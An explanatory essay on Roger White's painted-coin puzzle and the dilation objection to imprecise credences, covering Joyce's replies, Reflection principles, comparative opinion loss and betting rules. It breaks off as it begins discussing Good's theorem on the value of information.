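# Roger White's coin puzzle and the dilation objection to imprecise credences

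## What happens in the coin game, and why does the credence in heads widen?

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how degrees of belief should respond to evidence. Its basic measure is the *credence*, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person believes a proposition, where 1 is certainty that it is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. Many philosophers and statisticians think that when the evidence is thin, a rational person may, or even must, have an *imprecise credence*, which is a range such as 0.2 to 0.7 instead of a single number.

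The philosopher Roger White attacked such ranges in his 2010 paper "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence" ("mushy" is his word for imprecise). The paper centres on a game with one fair coin. You start with a credence of exactly 1/2 that the coin will land heads. You then see which side lands up, but not whether that side is heads. If the usual theory of imprecise credence is correct, your credence in heads now covers everything from 0 to 1.

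### Two urns

According to the orthodox theory, a rational person's credences must obey the laws of probability, so the credences in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1. When a rational person learns evidence E, and nothing more, they must also replace their old credence in any proposition A with their old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). This rule is called *conditionalization*.

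Two urns hold 100 marbles each. The first has 50 black marbles and 50 white ones, and someone is about to draw one at random. Your credence in black should be 1/2. This follows from what the philosopher David Lewis called the *Principal Principle*, the rule that your credence in an event should equal its objective chance if you know that chance and have no evidence that bears more directly on the outcome. The second urn also holds only black and white marbles, but you don't know how many of each. What should your credence be that a marble drawn at random from this urn is black?

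One old answer is 1/2 again, because your evidence favours neither colour. Under the *Principle of Indifference*, you should give equal precise credence to two propositions that your evidence supports equally.

Defenders of imprecise credence instead model your state of belief with a set of probability functions, the *representor*, which has a member for every opinion that the evidence leaves open. Some functions in the set give black a probability of 0, some 0.37, and some 1, so your credence in black is the range [0,1]. When evidence arrives, you conditionalize each function separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee that represents you as a whole, with each member holding a full set of precise opinions. It also notes that the range for a single proposition leaves out information. For the second urn, the probabilities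 of black and white add up to 1 on every function, but you can't tell that from the two ranges, which are both [0,1].

The main reason to use imprecise credences is that a credence of 1/2 for both urns hides a difference between them. The philosopher James Joyce, whose defence of imprecision is the most discussed in connection with White's game, distinguishes the *balance* of evidence (how far it favours one side) from its *weight* (how much of it there is). The evidence about the two urns is equally balanced, but there is hardly any about the second. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010), which argues against imprecise credences, Elga quotes Joyce's view that they are "the proper response to unspecific evidence" and Isaac Levi's view that a definite number would sometimes be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

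Defenders of precise credences can reasonably reply that a single probability function reflects the weight of evidence in its conditional probabilities. Suppose someone draws ten marbles from each urn with replacement, and all twenty are black. Your credence that the next marble from the first urn will be black should stay at 1/2, while your credence for the second urn should rise well above that. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this reply doesn't justify many people's preference for *betting* on the urn whose contents they know.

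In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many experimental subjects would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be the probabilities of drawing each color. If the subjects are maximizing expected value with one probability function, the first preference requires r > b and the second requires b + y > r + y, which simplifies to b > r, so no function satisfies both. A representor that gives red exactly 1/3 and blue anything from 0 to 2/3 can allow both preferences when combined with a suitable decision rule. It is less clear whether the preferences are rational. Some economists think they come from a sensible suspicion that whoever offers a bet has rigged the odds, and a precise credence can accommodate that suspicion too.

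### What White was defending

White's paper defends the Principle of Indifference, which has long had a poor reputation because there is often more than one way to divide up the possibilities. For example, the time that ice spends in a cloud is inversely related to the speed at which it falls. If the time lies between 1 and 2 in some units, the speed lies between 1/2 and 1. If you spread your credence evenly over the times, you are 2/3 confident that the time exceeds 4/3. But a time above 4/3 is the same thing as a speed below 3/4, which is the midpoint of the possible speeds, so spreading your credence evenly over the speeds would make you only 1/2 confident. A representor that contains all the probability functions over the possible times avoids this conflict because it treats both descriptions alike.

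On a stronger view, which White calls the *Chance Grounding Thesis*, only knowledge of chances can justify a precise credence. Without that knowledge, your credence should spread over all the chances that your evidence leaves open. The thesis gives the result that defenders of imprecise credences want in the case of the two urns, but it looks much too strict in other cases.

*A frequentist analysis of White's Coin Puzzle* (Lingamneni, 2014) quotes White's example of a box of chocolates in which four out of five have cherry fillings. You pick one at random, and a credence of 4/5 in cherry seems right. But the chocolate you picked is round with a swirl on top, and you have no idea what proportion of the round, swirled ones contain cherry. If you needed to know that proportion to have a precise credence, you would have to give up the 4/5.

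Lingamneni, a frequentist (someone who ties probabilities to frequencies in repeated trials), keeps the 4/5 without accepting Indifference as a general rule. Suppose 73% of a large sample of patients with a certain cancer survive five years. One patient has also worked with a chemical that may cause cancer, but there are only three case histories of such people. The frequentist uses the 73% for this patient, and can reach the 4/5 for the chocolates in the same way. So the chocolate example counts against the Chance Grounding Thesis but gives little support to Indifference. White needed an argument against imprecise credences as such, including those of people who never held the thesis, and the coin game is meant to be that argument.

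### The game and the five claims

You have no idea whether some proposition p is true, but you know that White knows. (Lingamneni suggests "Charibert I of France reigned before Chilperic I", a claim with a definite answer that hardly anyone knows.) White paints over both faces of a fair coin so that you can't tell heads from tails, then writes the true one of "p" and "not-p" on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. You know he has done this. He tosses the coin, and it lands showing "p".

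When "p" comes up, you learn that p is true if and only if the coin landed heads, but you don't learn whether p is true or whether the coin landed heads. The true label is on the heads side, so p is true if the coin landed heads and false if it landed tails. Had "not-p" come up, you would have learned instead that p is true if and only if the coin landed *tails*.

Write P for your credences before the toss and P+ for your credences after you see the label. White then lists five claims, each of which looks right taken alone:

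1. P(p) is imprecise; in the extreme case it is [0,1].
2. P(heads) = 1/2.
3. P+(p) = P+(heads).
4. P+(p) = P(p).
5. P+(heads) = P(heads).

These claims cannot all be true. Claims 2 and 5 imply that your credence in heads is still 1/2 after the toss. Claim 3 then implies that your credence in p is also 1/2 after the toss, and claim 4 implies that it was 1/2 from the start, which contradicts claim 1.

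Nobody in the debate wants to give up claim 2, which is the Principal Principle applied to a fair coin, or claim 3, which follows from what you learned from the label. White gives up claim 1. If your credence in p was 1/2 all along, as Indifference requires, the other four claims are true together. Joyce gives up claim 5 and accepts that your credence in heads should widen to match your credence in p. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), sides with White, and Lingamneni sides with Joyce for frequentist reasons. Topey takes both White and Joyce to accept claim 4, and it would be very strange if tossing a coin could give you a definite opinion about the order of two Frankish kings.

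Claim 4 depends on the coin being fair, while claim 5 depends on your opinion of p. If the coin landed heads four times in five, the true label would come up four times in five, and seeing "p" would be good evidence for p. Now suppose the coin is fair and you were already 90% sure of p when it landed showing "p". You should then be 90% sure that it landed heads. White can accept this, since claim 5 is supposed to hold for someone who has no idea about p. But it means that the label can change your credence in heads even when all your credences are precise, and the widening comes from this same effect.

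### The four cells

Pick one probability function from your representor, and let x be the probability that it gives to p. The coin is fair whether or not p is true, so on this function heads has probability 1/2 given p and 1/2 given not-p. (Topey notes that White's own proof relies on this independence without stating it, and finds the assumption highly plausible.) There are four ways things can turn out:

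| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | x/2, and "p" shows | x/2, and "not-p" shows |
| p is false | (1 − x)/2, and "not-p" shows | (1 − x)/2, and "p" shows |

The label "p" shows in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Their probabilities add up to x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, so "p" has the same probability of showing whatever x is. Conditionalizing on it is then simple:

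- P(heads given that "p" shows) = (x/2) ÷ (1/2) = x
- P(heads given that "not-p" shows) = ((1 − x)/2) ÷ (1/2) = 1 − x

The same table shows what happens to the probability of p. When "p" shows, the only cell left in which p is true is the top-left one, so the new probability of p is also x, as it was before the toss. (It is still x if "not-p" shows.) Since every function keeps its old value for p, the range for p can't shrink. To narrow it to 1/2, you would have to discard every function except those with x = 1/2, and the toss gives you no reason to do that, because all of the functions gave the same probability to the label that came up. So anyone who updates by conditionalization is committed to claim 4 and, if claim 1 is also true, must reject claim 5.

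At x = 0.1, the top two cells get 0.05 each and the bottom two get 0.45 each. The credence in heads therefore becomes 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 if "p" shows and 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 if "not-p" shows. At x = 0.9, it becomes 0.9 after "p" and 0.1 after "not-p". So if a representor's range for p runs from 0.1 to 0.9, its credence in heads widens from exactly 1/2 to [0.1, 0.9] whichever label shows, although which function gives which endpoint depends on the label.

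If you are completely ignorant about p, your credence in p is the whole range [0,1]. For each number in that range, some probability function in your set gives p that number, and once "p" shows, it gives heads the same number. Your credence in heads therefore widens from 1/2 to [0,1], and it would have done the same if "not-p" had shown. Updating works even for the functions that give p probability 0 or 1, because every function gives each label a 1/2 probability of showing, so updating never requires dividing by zero.

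This widening is awkward for the simplest version of the case for ranges. If the width of a range measured how little evidence you had, you would now have less evidence about heads than before the toss, yet you have lost none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though broadly sympathetic to imprecision, concedes that a range can be narrow for reasons other than having a lot of evidence, and that here it was narrow because the set-up was symmetric. This leaves the weaker claim that ranges *sometimes* capture the difference between the weight and the balance of evidence.

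### Dilation before White

Statisticians call this kind of widening *dilation*. For the exact definition, take a set of possible pieces of evidence of which you will learn exactly one, such as the two labels. The lower probability of a proposition A is the bottom of its range across the representor, and the upper probability is the top. In the version that Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), use, the evidence dilates A if, for every E in the set,

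lower P(A given E) < lower P(A) ≤ upper P(A) < upper P(A given E).

For heads in the coin game this reads 0 < 1/2 ≤ 1/2 < 1, whichever label E describes. The "every" matters. It's no surprise that a particular piece of news should leave someone less sure, and what makes dilation peculiar is that all the possible news has this effect. Nor does every imprecise credence in p produce it. If your range for p were [0.6, 0.9], heads would move to [0.6, 0.9] after "p" and to [0.1, 0.4] after "not-p". Both ranges are less precise than 1/2, but neither contains it, so this is not dilation in the strict sense. For that, the range for p has to extend to both sides of 1/2. (Claim 5 fails either way.)

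Dilation was known decades before White's paper appeared. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, someone who maximizes expected utility can expect to gain by looking at free evidence before deciding. Levi and the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld wrote to Good with an example in which the evidence dilated a credence, and Good mentioned the correspondence in a 1974 follow-up paper, the first published record of the effect. The example threatened the theorem because dilation, as Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) explain in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, reduces precision whatever the evidence turns out to be, and it is hard to see why anyone should welcome free information that is certain to make their credence less precise.

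Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities contains what became the standard example of dilation. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second result may depend on the first in a way you don't know. Each toss taken alone has probability 1/2 of heads, but the probability that both land heads could be anything from 0 (if the second toss always comes out opposite to the first) to 1/2 (if it always matches). You then learn that the second toss landed heads. The probability that the first did too is the probability of two heads divided by 1/2, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Learning that the second toss landed tails would have had the same effect. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993, and in 1994 Seidenfeld discussed a game much like White's, with a coin of unknown bias in place of p. White reports that he found out only later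 that the phenomenon was already familiar.

The 1993 study tied dilation to a failure of *stochastic independence*, the condition that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If A and E are independent on every function in the representor, then P(A given E) equals P(A) on every function, so learning E can't change the range for A. (Stating exactly when dilation does occur is harder. Pedersen and Wheeler proposed a full characterization, but *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* (Nielsen and Stewart 2021) identifies exceptions.) The possible dependence is explicit in Walley's example but easy to miss in White's game, because the toss has nothing to do with whether p is true. But the event you observe is the label, and the probability of heads together with "p" showing is x/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4. These are equal only when x = 1/2. On every other function,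 heads and seeing "p" are correlated, positively if x is above 1/2 and negatively if it is below.

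## Does the label that shows tell you anything about heads?

White finds the widening absurd because nothing seems to justify it. You knew before the toss that the coin was fair, and you still know it. You have learned only that the coin landed heads if and only if a certain proposition is true, and you have no opinion about that proposition. To White, this doesn't seem to be evidence about how the coin landed.

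The Principal Principle doesn't settle the matter by itself, because it no longer applies once you have evidence that bears more directly on the outcome. Someone who scrapes off the paint and looks still knows that the coin is fair, but should no longer be 50% confident of heads. So White also has to claim that the label is not evidence of this kind. It clearly is for a person who is 90% sure of p, and the dispute is about whether it is for a person who has no idea whether p is true.

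### Joyce's reply

Joyce answered this question in "A Defence of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making" (2010). The label makes no difference to heads only on a function that gives p exactly 1/2. So if you treat the label as irrelevant, you are insisting that every function in your representor gives p exactly 1/2. The Principle of Indifference requires this, but defenders of imprecise credences reject the requirement. In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote, Joyce distinguishes two ways in which one event can be "uninformative about" another. The two may be stochastically independent, or they may interact in a way you don't know. Joyce thinks the coin game is a case of unknown interaction, and that you have no justification for treating it as independence.

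Suppose someone wires a lamp to the coin so that it lights up for one of the two results, but you don't know which. The lamp comes on. Anyone who knows the wiring can tell how the coin landed. You can't, but it would be strange to conclude that the lamp has no bearing on whether the coin landed heads. In White's game, whether p is true plays the role of the wiring. White would presumably say that your reasons for the two possible wirings are balanced and so cancel out, but that reply relies on Indifference again.

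Suppose instead that White tells you the coin landed heads before you see the label. The true label is on the heads side, so your credence that "p" is showing should now equal your credence in p. If that is [0,1], learning "heads" has widened your credence about the label from 1/2 to [0,1], which seems unremarkable. But on any single probability function, if heads is evidence about the label, then the label is evidence about heads. So anyone with an imprecise credence in p who accepts this widening must also accept the strange one, where seeing the label widens their credence in heads.

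Lingamneni defends the relevance of the label by counting tosses. Suppose you play many rounds, each with a new proposition, and all the propositions are true. Half of all the tosses land heads, but every toss that shows the proposition rather than its negation lands heads. If all the propositions were false, none of the tosses showing the proposition would land heads. So once you see the label, the toss belongs to a second class whose frequency of heads you don't know. You still know that half of all tosses land heads, but that is no longer the only frequency that applies. You don't have to widen your credence in heads, though, because you can still use the class of all tosses, just as Lingamneni uses the whole box in the chocolate example.

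Joyce's reply shows that White's premise already contains the conclusion, but the premise could still be true. An argument can reasonably move from a judgement about one case to the principle behind it, and White could say that the label's irrelevance to heads is more obvious than anything in the theory of imprecise credences. The strength of the argument then depends largely on how far to trust that intuition.

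### "If and only if" with precise credences

Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum, in "Intuitive Dilation?" (2015), argue that the intuition that the label tells you nothing about heads deserves little trust. In the coin game, you learn an "if and only if" statement, and they point out that updating on such statements gives surprising results even when every credence is precise.

Suppose you are 80% confident that it rained in Lisbon yesterday and 60% confident that it rained in Osaka, and you treat the two as independent. A friend who has checked tells you that it rained either in both cities or in neither. Before you heard this, the probability of rain in both was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the probability of rain in neither was 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Your credence in rain in each city should therefore rise to 0.48/0.56, or about 86%, which is higher than both of your original credences and not their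 average of 70%.

The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. In general, if A and B are independent, learning "A if and only if B" gives both of them new odds equal to the product of their old odds. In the rain example, the new odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7. A fair coin has odds of 1, so when you learn that heads is true if and only if p is, the new odds of both are the old odds of p. Your credence in heads therefore moves to match your credence in p, which doesn't change, however weak your grounds for it.

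The rule also shows how much White's intuition commits him to. Unless you were already certain about A, learning "A if and only if B" leaves your credence in A unchanged only when the odds of B are 1, which means a credence of 1/2. Some philosophers have built on this to argue that the Principal Principle by itself implies Indifference. Suppose a medical test has a 0.8 chance of being positive. If learning that the test is positive if and only if some unrelated proposition is true should never change your credence of 0.8, then your credence in that proposition must be 1/2. But this argument relies on the same intuition about "if and only if" as White's. Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) argue that the Principal Principle does not imply Indifference. They also find problems with using probabilistic independence to explain which evidence still allows you to match your credence to a known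 chance.

Hart and Titelbaum's point seriously weakens the idea that the label *can't* matter, but it does less to explain away the game's other oddities. If your credence in p is precise, one label can raise your credence in heads only if the other lowers it, but if your credence in p is imprecise, both labels can widen your credence in heads.

### Can the label matter and still leave heads at 1/2?

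Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. They agree with Joyce that the label and the toss are dependent. But they also think that White can consistently treat the label as irrelevant to your estimate for heads, because independence splits into three notions once there are many probability functions:

- F is *epistemically irrelevant* to E if the range for E stays the same whether you learn F or not-F.
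- E and F are *epistemically independent* if each is epistemically irrelevant to the other.
- E and F are *completely stochastically independent* if they are stochastically independent on every function.

For a single probability function, these conditions are equivalent (leaving aside events with probability 0 or 1). For a set of functions, complete stochastic independence implies epistemic independence, which implies irrelevance, but neither converse holds.

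Pedersen and Wheeler illustrate the gap with a coin thick enough to land on its edge. It lands black with probability 0.3, white with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. After each of two tosses, someone announces the colour, but if the coin is on its edge they announce "black" or "white" for reasons you know nothing about. Your range for "black" on either toss is [0.3, 0.7] and stays the same whatever you hear about the other toss, so the two announcements are epistemically independent. But some functions in your representor correlate them, because for all you know the announcer's choice on the second toss depends on the first.

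Their version of White's game replaces p with the toss of a second coin, whose bias you don't know, and the label with a truthful announcement that the two coins match or that they differ. In White's terms, their model gives the label "p" a probability of 1/2 and stipulates that heads has a probability of 1/2 given that label. They use the model mainly to prove that imprecise models are flexible enough to fit both intuitions, and are less concerned with defending it as the correct one.

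The stipulation is harmless if the model covers only heads and the label, but it causes a problem once the model also includes p. When "p" shows, heads and p are true in exactly the same cases, so if heads has probability 1/2, p does too. If "not-p" shows and heads stays at 1/2, p also has probability 1/2. On any one function, the probability of p before the toss is a weighted average of its probabilities after the two labels, so it must have been 1/2 as well. This argument never assumes that p and the toss are independent, so allowing some functions to correlate them doesn't avoid the result.

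The geometry of the model gives the same result. The probability functions on which p and the fair toss are independent form a line, with one point for each probability p could have. The functions on which heads has probability 1/2 both before and after you see the label form another line. The two lines cross at a single point, where each of the four combinations of heads or tails with p or not-p has probability 1/4, so p has probability 1/2.

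Someone who starts with [0,1] for p and ends with 1/2 for heads can't have conditionalized every function, because that would give heads every value from 0 to 1. The model keeps only the value 1/2 for heads, and its credence in p jumps from [0,1] to 1/2 whichever label shows, which White and Joyce both wanted to avoid. Pedersen and Wheeler say that they need a different method of construction for the opposite direction, in which learning "heads" widens your credence about the announcement. This is a real drawback, because a believer with one representor, updated in the standard way, cannot have both halves of their compromise.

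They also defend the estimate of 1/2 with a betting game. Whenever the two coins match, you guess whether both landed heads or both landed tails, and win or lose one euro. If you choose your guess by flipping another fair coin, your expected loss is zero whatever the bias of the second coin. This is true, but the extra flip alone guarantees it. If the second coin has bias β, then given a match the fair coin landed heads with probability β, and a random guess is right with probability β/2 + (1 − β)/2 = 1/2. Every function in a *widened* representor gives the same result. Someone whose credence in heads is [0,1] can therefore adopt the same strategy for the same reason, so the game doesn't support the credence of 1/2.

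### Changing the rules

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* (2014), Bradley and Steele examined two more systematic ways to avoid or reduce dilation. One is to change the updating rule, and the other is to restrict which states of belief count as reasonable so that dilation never arises.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg had a theory of the first kind, in which you always use the most precise estimate available. Pedersen and Wheeler note that this rules out dilation but conflicts with conditionalization. In the coin game, for example, if you keep heads at 1/2 and p at [0,1] after "p" shows, you have different credences in two propositions that you know to be equivalent. If you move p to 1/2 as well, the toss has given you a definite opinion about p. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern proposed a different remedy, a second-order principle for deciding whether a particular hypothesis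 is worth updating on a particular piece of evidence. They then have to explain what the second-order probabilities mean.

Heads dilates only if the range for p extends to both sides of 1/2, but banning such ranges would not prevent dilation. Suppose your range for p is [0.6, 0.9], and let q be the proposition that p is true *and* a fair die shows a number from 1 to 4. The die is independent of p, so you get your range for q by multiplying your range for p by 2/3, which gives [0.4, 0.6]. If White now writes q and its negation on the coin, heads will dilate. With a suitable chance device, you can construct such a proposition from any imprecise range for p (if the whole range is at or below 1/2, start with not-p). To rule out dilation altogether, you would have to ban imprecise credences in everything that you can combine with an independent chance event, which would leave almost nothing of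 the view.

### The same loss without numbers

Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, think that Joyce, along with Hart and Titelbaum, has adequately answered the objection that the label is irrelevant. They are more worried that you can foresee the widening, and they ask whether this problem is specific to imprecise credences. To find out, they drop numerical credences and use only judgements of the form "I am at least as confident in A as in B". If you are at least as confident in each as in the other, you are equally confident in both. If you make neither judgement, A and B are incomparable for you.

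Their rule for updating is that, after learning E, you are at least as confident in A as in B if and only if you were already at least as confident in "E and A" as in "E and B". They add a weak norm for judgements at a single time: if you are at least as confident in "A but not B" as in "B but not A", you should be at least as confident in A as in B. They use a second coin of unknown bias, but the argument works just as well with p:

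1. Before the toss you are equally confident in heads and tails, while p and not-p are incomparable.
2. Suppose that "p" shows and you are still equally confident in heads and tails.
3. By the updating rule, you were already equally confident in "heads and p" and "tails and not-p".
4. The first of these is heads without not-p, and the second is not-p without heads. So you were equally confident in heads and not-p.
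5. In the same way, you were equally confident in tails and p.
6. Since you were equally confident in heads and tails, you were equally confident in p and not-p, which contradicts step 1.

So you must lose your opinion about heads and tails when either "p" or "not-p" shows. Giving up the extra norm leads to a result that is even harder to accept. You have no more reason to compare "heads and p" with "heads and not-p" than to compare p with not-p. If step 3 holds, "tails and not-p" is then incomparable with "heads and not-p", so you would lose your opinion about the toss simply by learning that p is false, even though the truth about p on its own has no connection with the coin.

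This is good evidence that the puzzle doesn't depend on sets of probability functions. But Eva and Stern note a limit to how far the puzzle generalizes. If you know that the coin is somewhat more likely to land heads than tails, a representor with [0,1] for p still makes you lose that opinion when the label shows, but in the purely comparative setting you can keep it without breaking any of the norms. So some of the opinion loss comes from the representor.

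Eva and Stern conclude that the fair coin case forces you to give up one of three principles, and they don't choose which. You can give up the comparative version of the Principal Principle and refuse to compare heads with tails from the start, even though you know the coin is fair. You can give up the idea that total lack of evidence calls for suspending judgement, and be equally confident in p and not-p. Or you can give up a comparative version of *Reflection*, the principle that if you know which attitude you will rationally hold after learning more and forgetting nothing, you should hold it now.

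White would take the second option, which commits him to nothing he hadn't already accepted. But a general rule of equal confidence faces the old problem of how to divide up the possibilities. Suppose you have no evidence about two propositions, r and s. If you divide the possibilities into the four combinations of r and s with their negations, you must be equally confident in "r and s" and "not-r and s". If you divide them into r, "not-r and s" and "not-r and not-s", you must be equally confident in r and "not-r and s". You must then be exactly as confident in r as in "r and s", which is absurd. Eva and Stern mention a milder version, in which equal confidence is permissible but not required. This version doesn't demand the absurd result in general, but it still allows a rational person to treat the fair coin and the unknown proposition alike.

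Only the third option guarantees that your judgements reflect the difference between the two. Eva and Stern suggest that you could soften this option by still deferring to any definite comparison that you know you will make later, but not to a later lack of opinion, since that gives you little guidance. They have a doubt about this themselves, because you will lack the opinion precisely as a result of having more evidence than you have now.

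## Is it irrational to foresee that your credence will widen?

Before White tosses the coin, you can work out that your credence in heads will soon be [0,1], whichever label shows. White thinks this foresight is enough to refute the usual theory of imprecise credence. By Reflection, you should already hold the credence you know you will rationally hold later, so your credence in heads should be [0,1] before the toss. But you know the coin is fair, and painting over its faces gives you no reason to ignore that.

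Bas van Fraassen introduced Reflection in 1984 as a principle about precise credences. Under Reflection, your present credence in A, on the supposition that your later credence in A will be r, should be r. The principle has well-known exceptions. If you expect to be drunk this evening, you shouldn't adopt this evening's opinions now. But in the coin game you expect only to learn something true and to respond to it rationally.

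### Are the two later states the same?

Joyce replies that you could end up in either of two different states, depending on how the coin lands. The credence functions that give heads a high probability if the coin lands "p" are the ones that give heads a low probability if the coin lands "not-p". So the two states have the same range of probabilities for heads but are, in Joyce's word, "complementary".

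Topey objects that the difference is in your belief about how *heads* is connected with p, not in your attitude to *heads* itself. People with precise credences can foresee differences of that kind too, and Reflection still applies to them. In Topey's example, the Birthday Predicament, Mark can't remember who came to his party. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda came, 0.7 that Becky came and 0.7 that Carl came. Jill, who remembers everything, warns him that tomorrow she will tell him either that Amanda came if and only if Becky did, or that Amanda came if and only if Carl did. According to Topey, either message would move Mark's credence that Amanda came to 0.5, so he should move it there today, even though the two messages would leave him with different beliefs about whose attendance matched Amanda's.

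The figure of 0.5 isn't quite right, because Mark should also consider how Jill chooses between the messages when both are true. If the guests came independently and she chooses at random, his credence about Amanda should be about 0.43 after the warning and stay there after either message, so Topey's point still holds.

But there is a reason why the point holds for precise credences and not for ranges. With one probability function, your present credence is the average of your possible later credences, weighted by how likely you are to reach each of them. If they are all 0.43, the average is 0.43, whatever else the messages change. To average ranges, you also need to know which values go together. On a function that gives p probability x, heads moves to x after one label and to 1 − x after the other. The labels are equally likely, so the average is

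x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2.

So every function in your representor satisfies van Fraassen's principle, but the range for heads doesn't, because it leaves out that any function giving heads a high value after one label gives it a low value after the other.

Topey has another argument, which begins with Joyce's claim that your attitude to heads after "p" differs from your attitude to heads after "not-p":

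1. After "p", you have the same attitude to heads as to p.
2. After "not-p", you have the same attitude to heads as to not-p.
3. The toss doesn't change your attitude to p or to not-p.
4. So you must have had different attitudes to p and not-p from the start.

Yet you had exactly the same evidence for each, namely none. Topey thinks it absurd that the same evidence could justify different attitudes.

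Joyce can accept the conclusion. Suppose you have the same attitude to two propositions exactly when every function gives them the same number. You then have the same attitude to heads and tails before the toss, but not to p and not-p, since a function that gives 0.9 to one gives 0.1 to the other. This condition can hold even when you aren't certain that the two propositions have the same truth value. If you toss a coin of unknown bias twice, every function can give heads the same probability on both tosses, although you know the results may differ. Topey suspects that any such condition would be far too strict because it would require that certainty.

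The representor as a whole still reflects your lack of evidence about p, because swapping p and not-p throughout leaves the set unchanged. Joyce must deny that you are equally confident in p and not-p, but most defenders of imprecise credences deny that anyway.

### Which version of Reflection is right?

The principle now called *Identity Reflection* applies to whole representors. Your present representor, conditional on your later representor being a certain set, should be that set. Molinari (2024), in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*, proves that you satisfy it if you are certain that you will conditionalize on whichever of several possible pieces of evidence turns out to be true.

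The coin game fits this result. Every function in your later representor assigns probability 1 to heads and p having the same truth value if "p" shows, and to their having opposite truth values if "not-p" shows. Supposing that you will have the first of these representors therefore amounts to supposing that "p" will show. Your credence in heads conditional on that supposition is already [0,1], even though your unconditional credence can stay at 1/2.

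Sarah Moss, who named Identity Reflection, worries that it is hard to use. As Molinari reads her, this is because people usually lack, or can't easily access, opinions conditional on a full description of their later state of belief. She proposed *Pointwise Reflection*, which deals with one proposition at a time. It requires that, on the supposition that your later range for A will be S, all your present values for A lie within S. Your credence in heads meets this requirement because 1/2 lies within [0,1].

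Molinari shows that Pointwise Reflection needs a restriction. Suppose you know that the chance of p is either 0.4 or 0.6, and your representor has just one function for each. After you see either label, your only values for heads will be 0.4 and 0.6, which don't include your present value of 0.5. It does hold for conditionalizers whose representors are *convex*, meaning they include every weighted average of their members.

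Even with this restriction, the principle is rather weak. In another of Molinari's examples, Lucy reads only partisan newspapers, which report the polls only when the Democrats are well ahead. When the papers report nothing, her credence in a Democratic win is [0.01, 0.99]. When they learn this, Martha adopts the same range and Stewart adopts a credence of 1/2. Both satisfy Pointwise Reflection, but only Martha follows Lucy in suspending judgement. Molinari concludes that when you are sure you will conditionalize, Pointwise Reflection follows from Identity Reflection and is not an alternative to it.

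Reflection therefore doesn't refute imprecise credences unless White can show that it should apply to the range for a single proposition. Dilation also doesn't have to increase your overall uncertainty. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen (2022) measure overall uncertainty by the largest disagreement between any two probability functions in your set about any proposition. If your range for p is [0.1, 0.9], the largest disagreement is 0.8 both before and after the toss, though it concerns only p before and both p and heads after. But you foresee losing a useful opinion about heads, which can cost you money.

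### Bets on heads

White considers two rules for betting with imprecise credences. The *Liberal* rule allows you to take a bet if at least one function in your representor gives it positive expected value. The *Conservative* rule allows you to take it only if every function does. Suppose you play the coin game many times, each time with a new proposition you know nothing about, and someone offers you a bet on heads after each toss.

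If the bet risks $2 to win $1, its expected value in dollars after "p" shows is x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2. This is positive for functions with x above 2/3, so the Liberal rule allows the bet. After "not-p" shows, the expected value is 1 − 3x, which is positive for functions with x below 1/3, so the rule allows the bet again. But if you take the bet after every toss, every function gives an average loss of $0.50 a round, and no function gives the bet a positive expected value after both labels.

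The Conservative rule avoids this loss but makes you refuse favorable bets. For example, if you always take a bet that risks $1 to win $2, you gain an average of $0.50 a round on every function. But after "p" shows, the bet's value is 3x − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 2, and after "not-p" it is 2 − 3x, which has the same range. Since the value could be negative in both cases, the rule makes you refuse the bet every time.

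You can avoid both mistakes by choosing a policy before the toss. The table gives each policy's expected value in dollars per round.

| Policy | Risk $2 to win $1 | Risk $1 to win $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bet only after "p" | (3x − 2)/2 | (3x − 1)/2 |
| Bet only after "not-p" | (1 − 3x)/2 | (2 − 3x)/2 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 |

On every credence function, always taking the unfavourable bet is worse than never taking it, and always taking the favourable bet is better than never taking it. So if you compare whole policies, you have no reason to take the unfavourable bet or turn down the favourable one.

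The difficulty is sticking to the policy. Suppose you decided always to take the favourable bet, and "p" has just shown. Under the Liberal rule, taking the bet is still permissible, so you only have to follow your policy when your beliefs leave the choice open. But then two people with the same beliefs and options may have to act differently because only one of them adopted a policy. Under the Conservative rule, the policy tells you to take a bet that the rule now forbids, so you can stick to the policy only by breaking the rule.

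Elga's 2010 argument doesn't depend on dilation. Someone offers you two bets on the same proposition, one after the other, which together guarantee a profit of $5. If your credence in the proposition covers a wide enough range, it seems permissible to refuse both bets. Elga argues that no satisfactory rule for acting on imprecise credences can forbid refusing both.

### Paying not to look

Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision is easy to explain when your credences are precise. After getting the information, you can still choose whatever you would have chosen without it, and you will choose something else only if it has a higher expected value given what you have learned. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe the theorem as the apparent platitude that you should "look before you leap", though they argue that it may be false.

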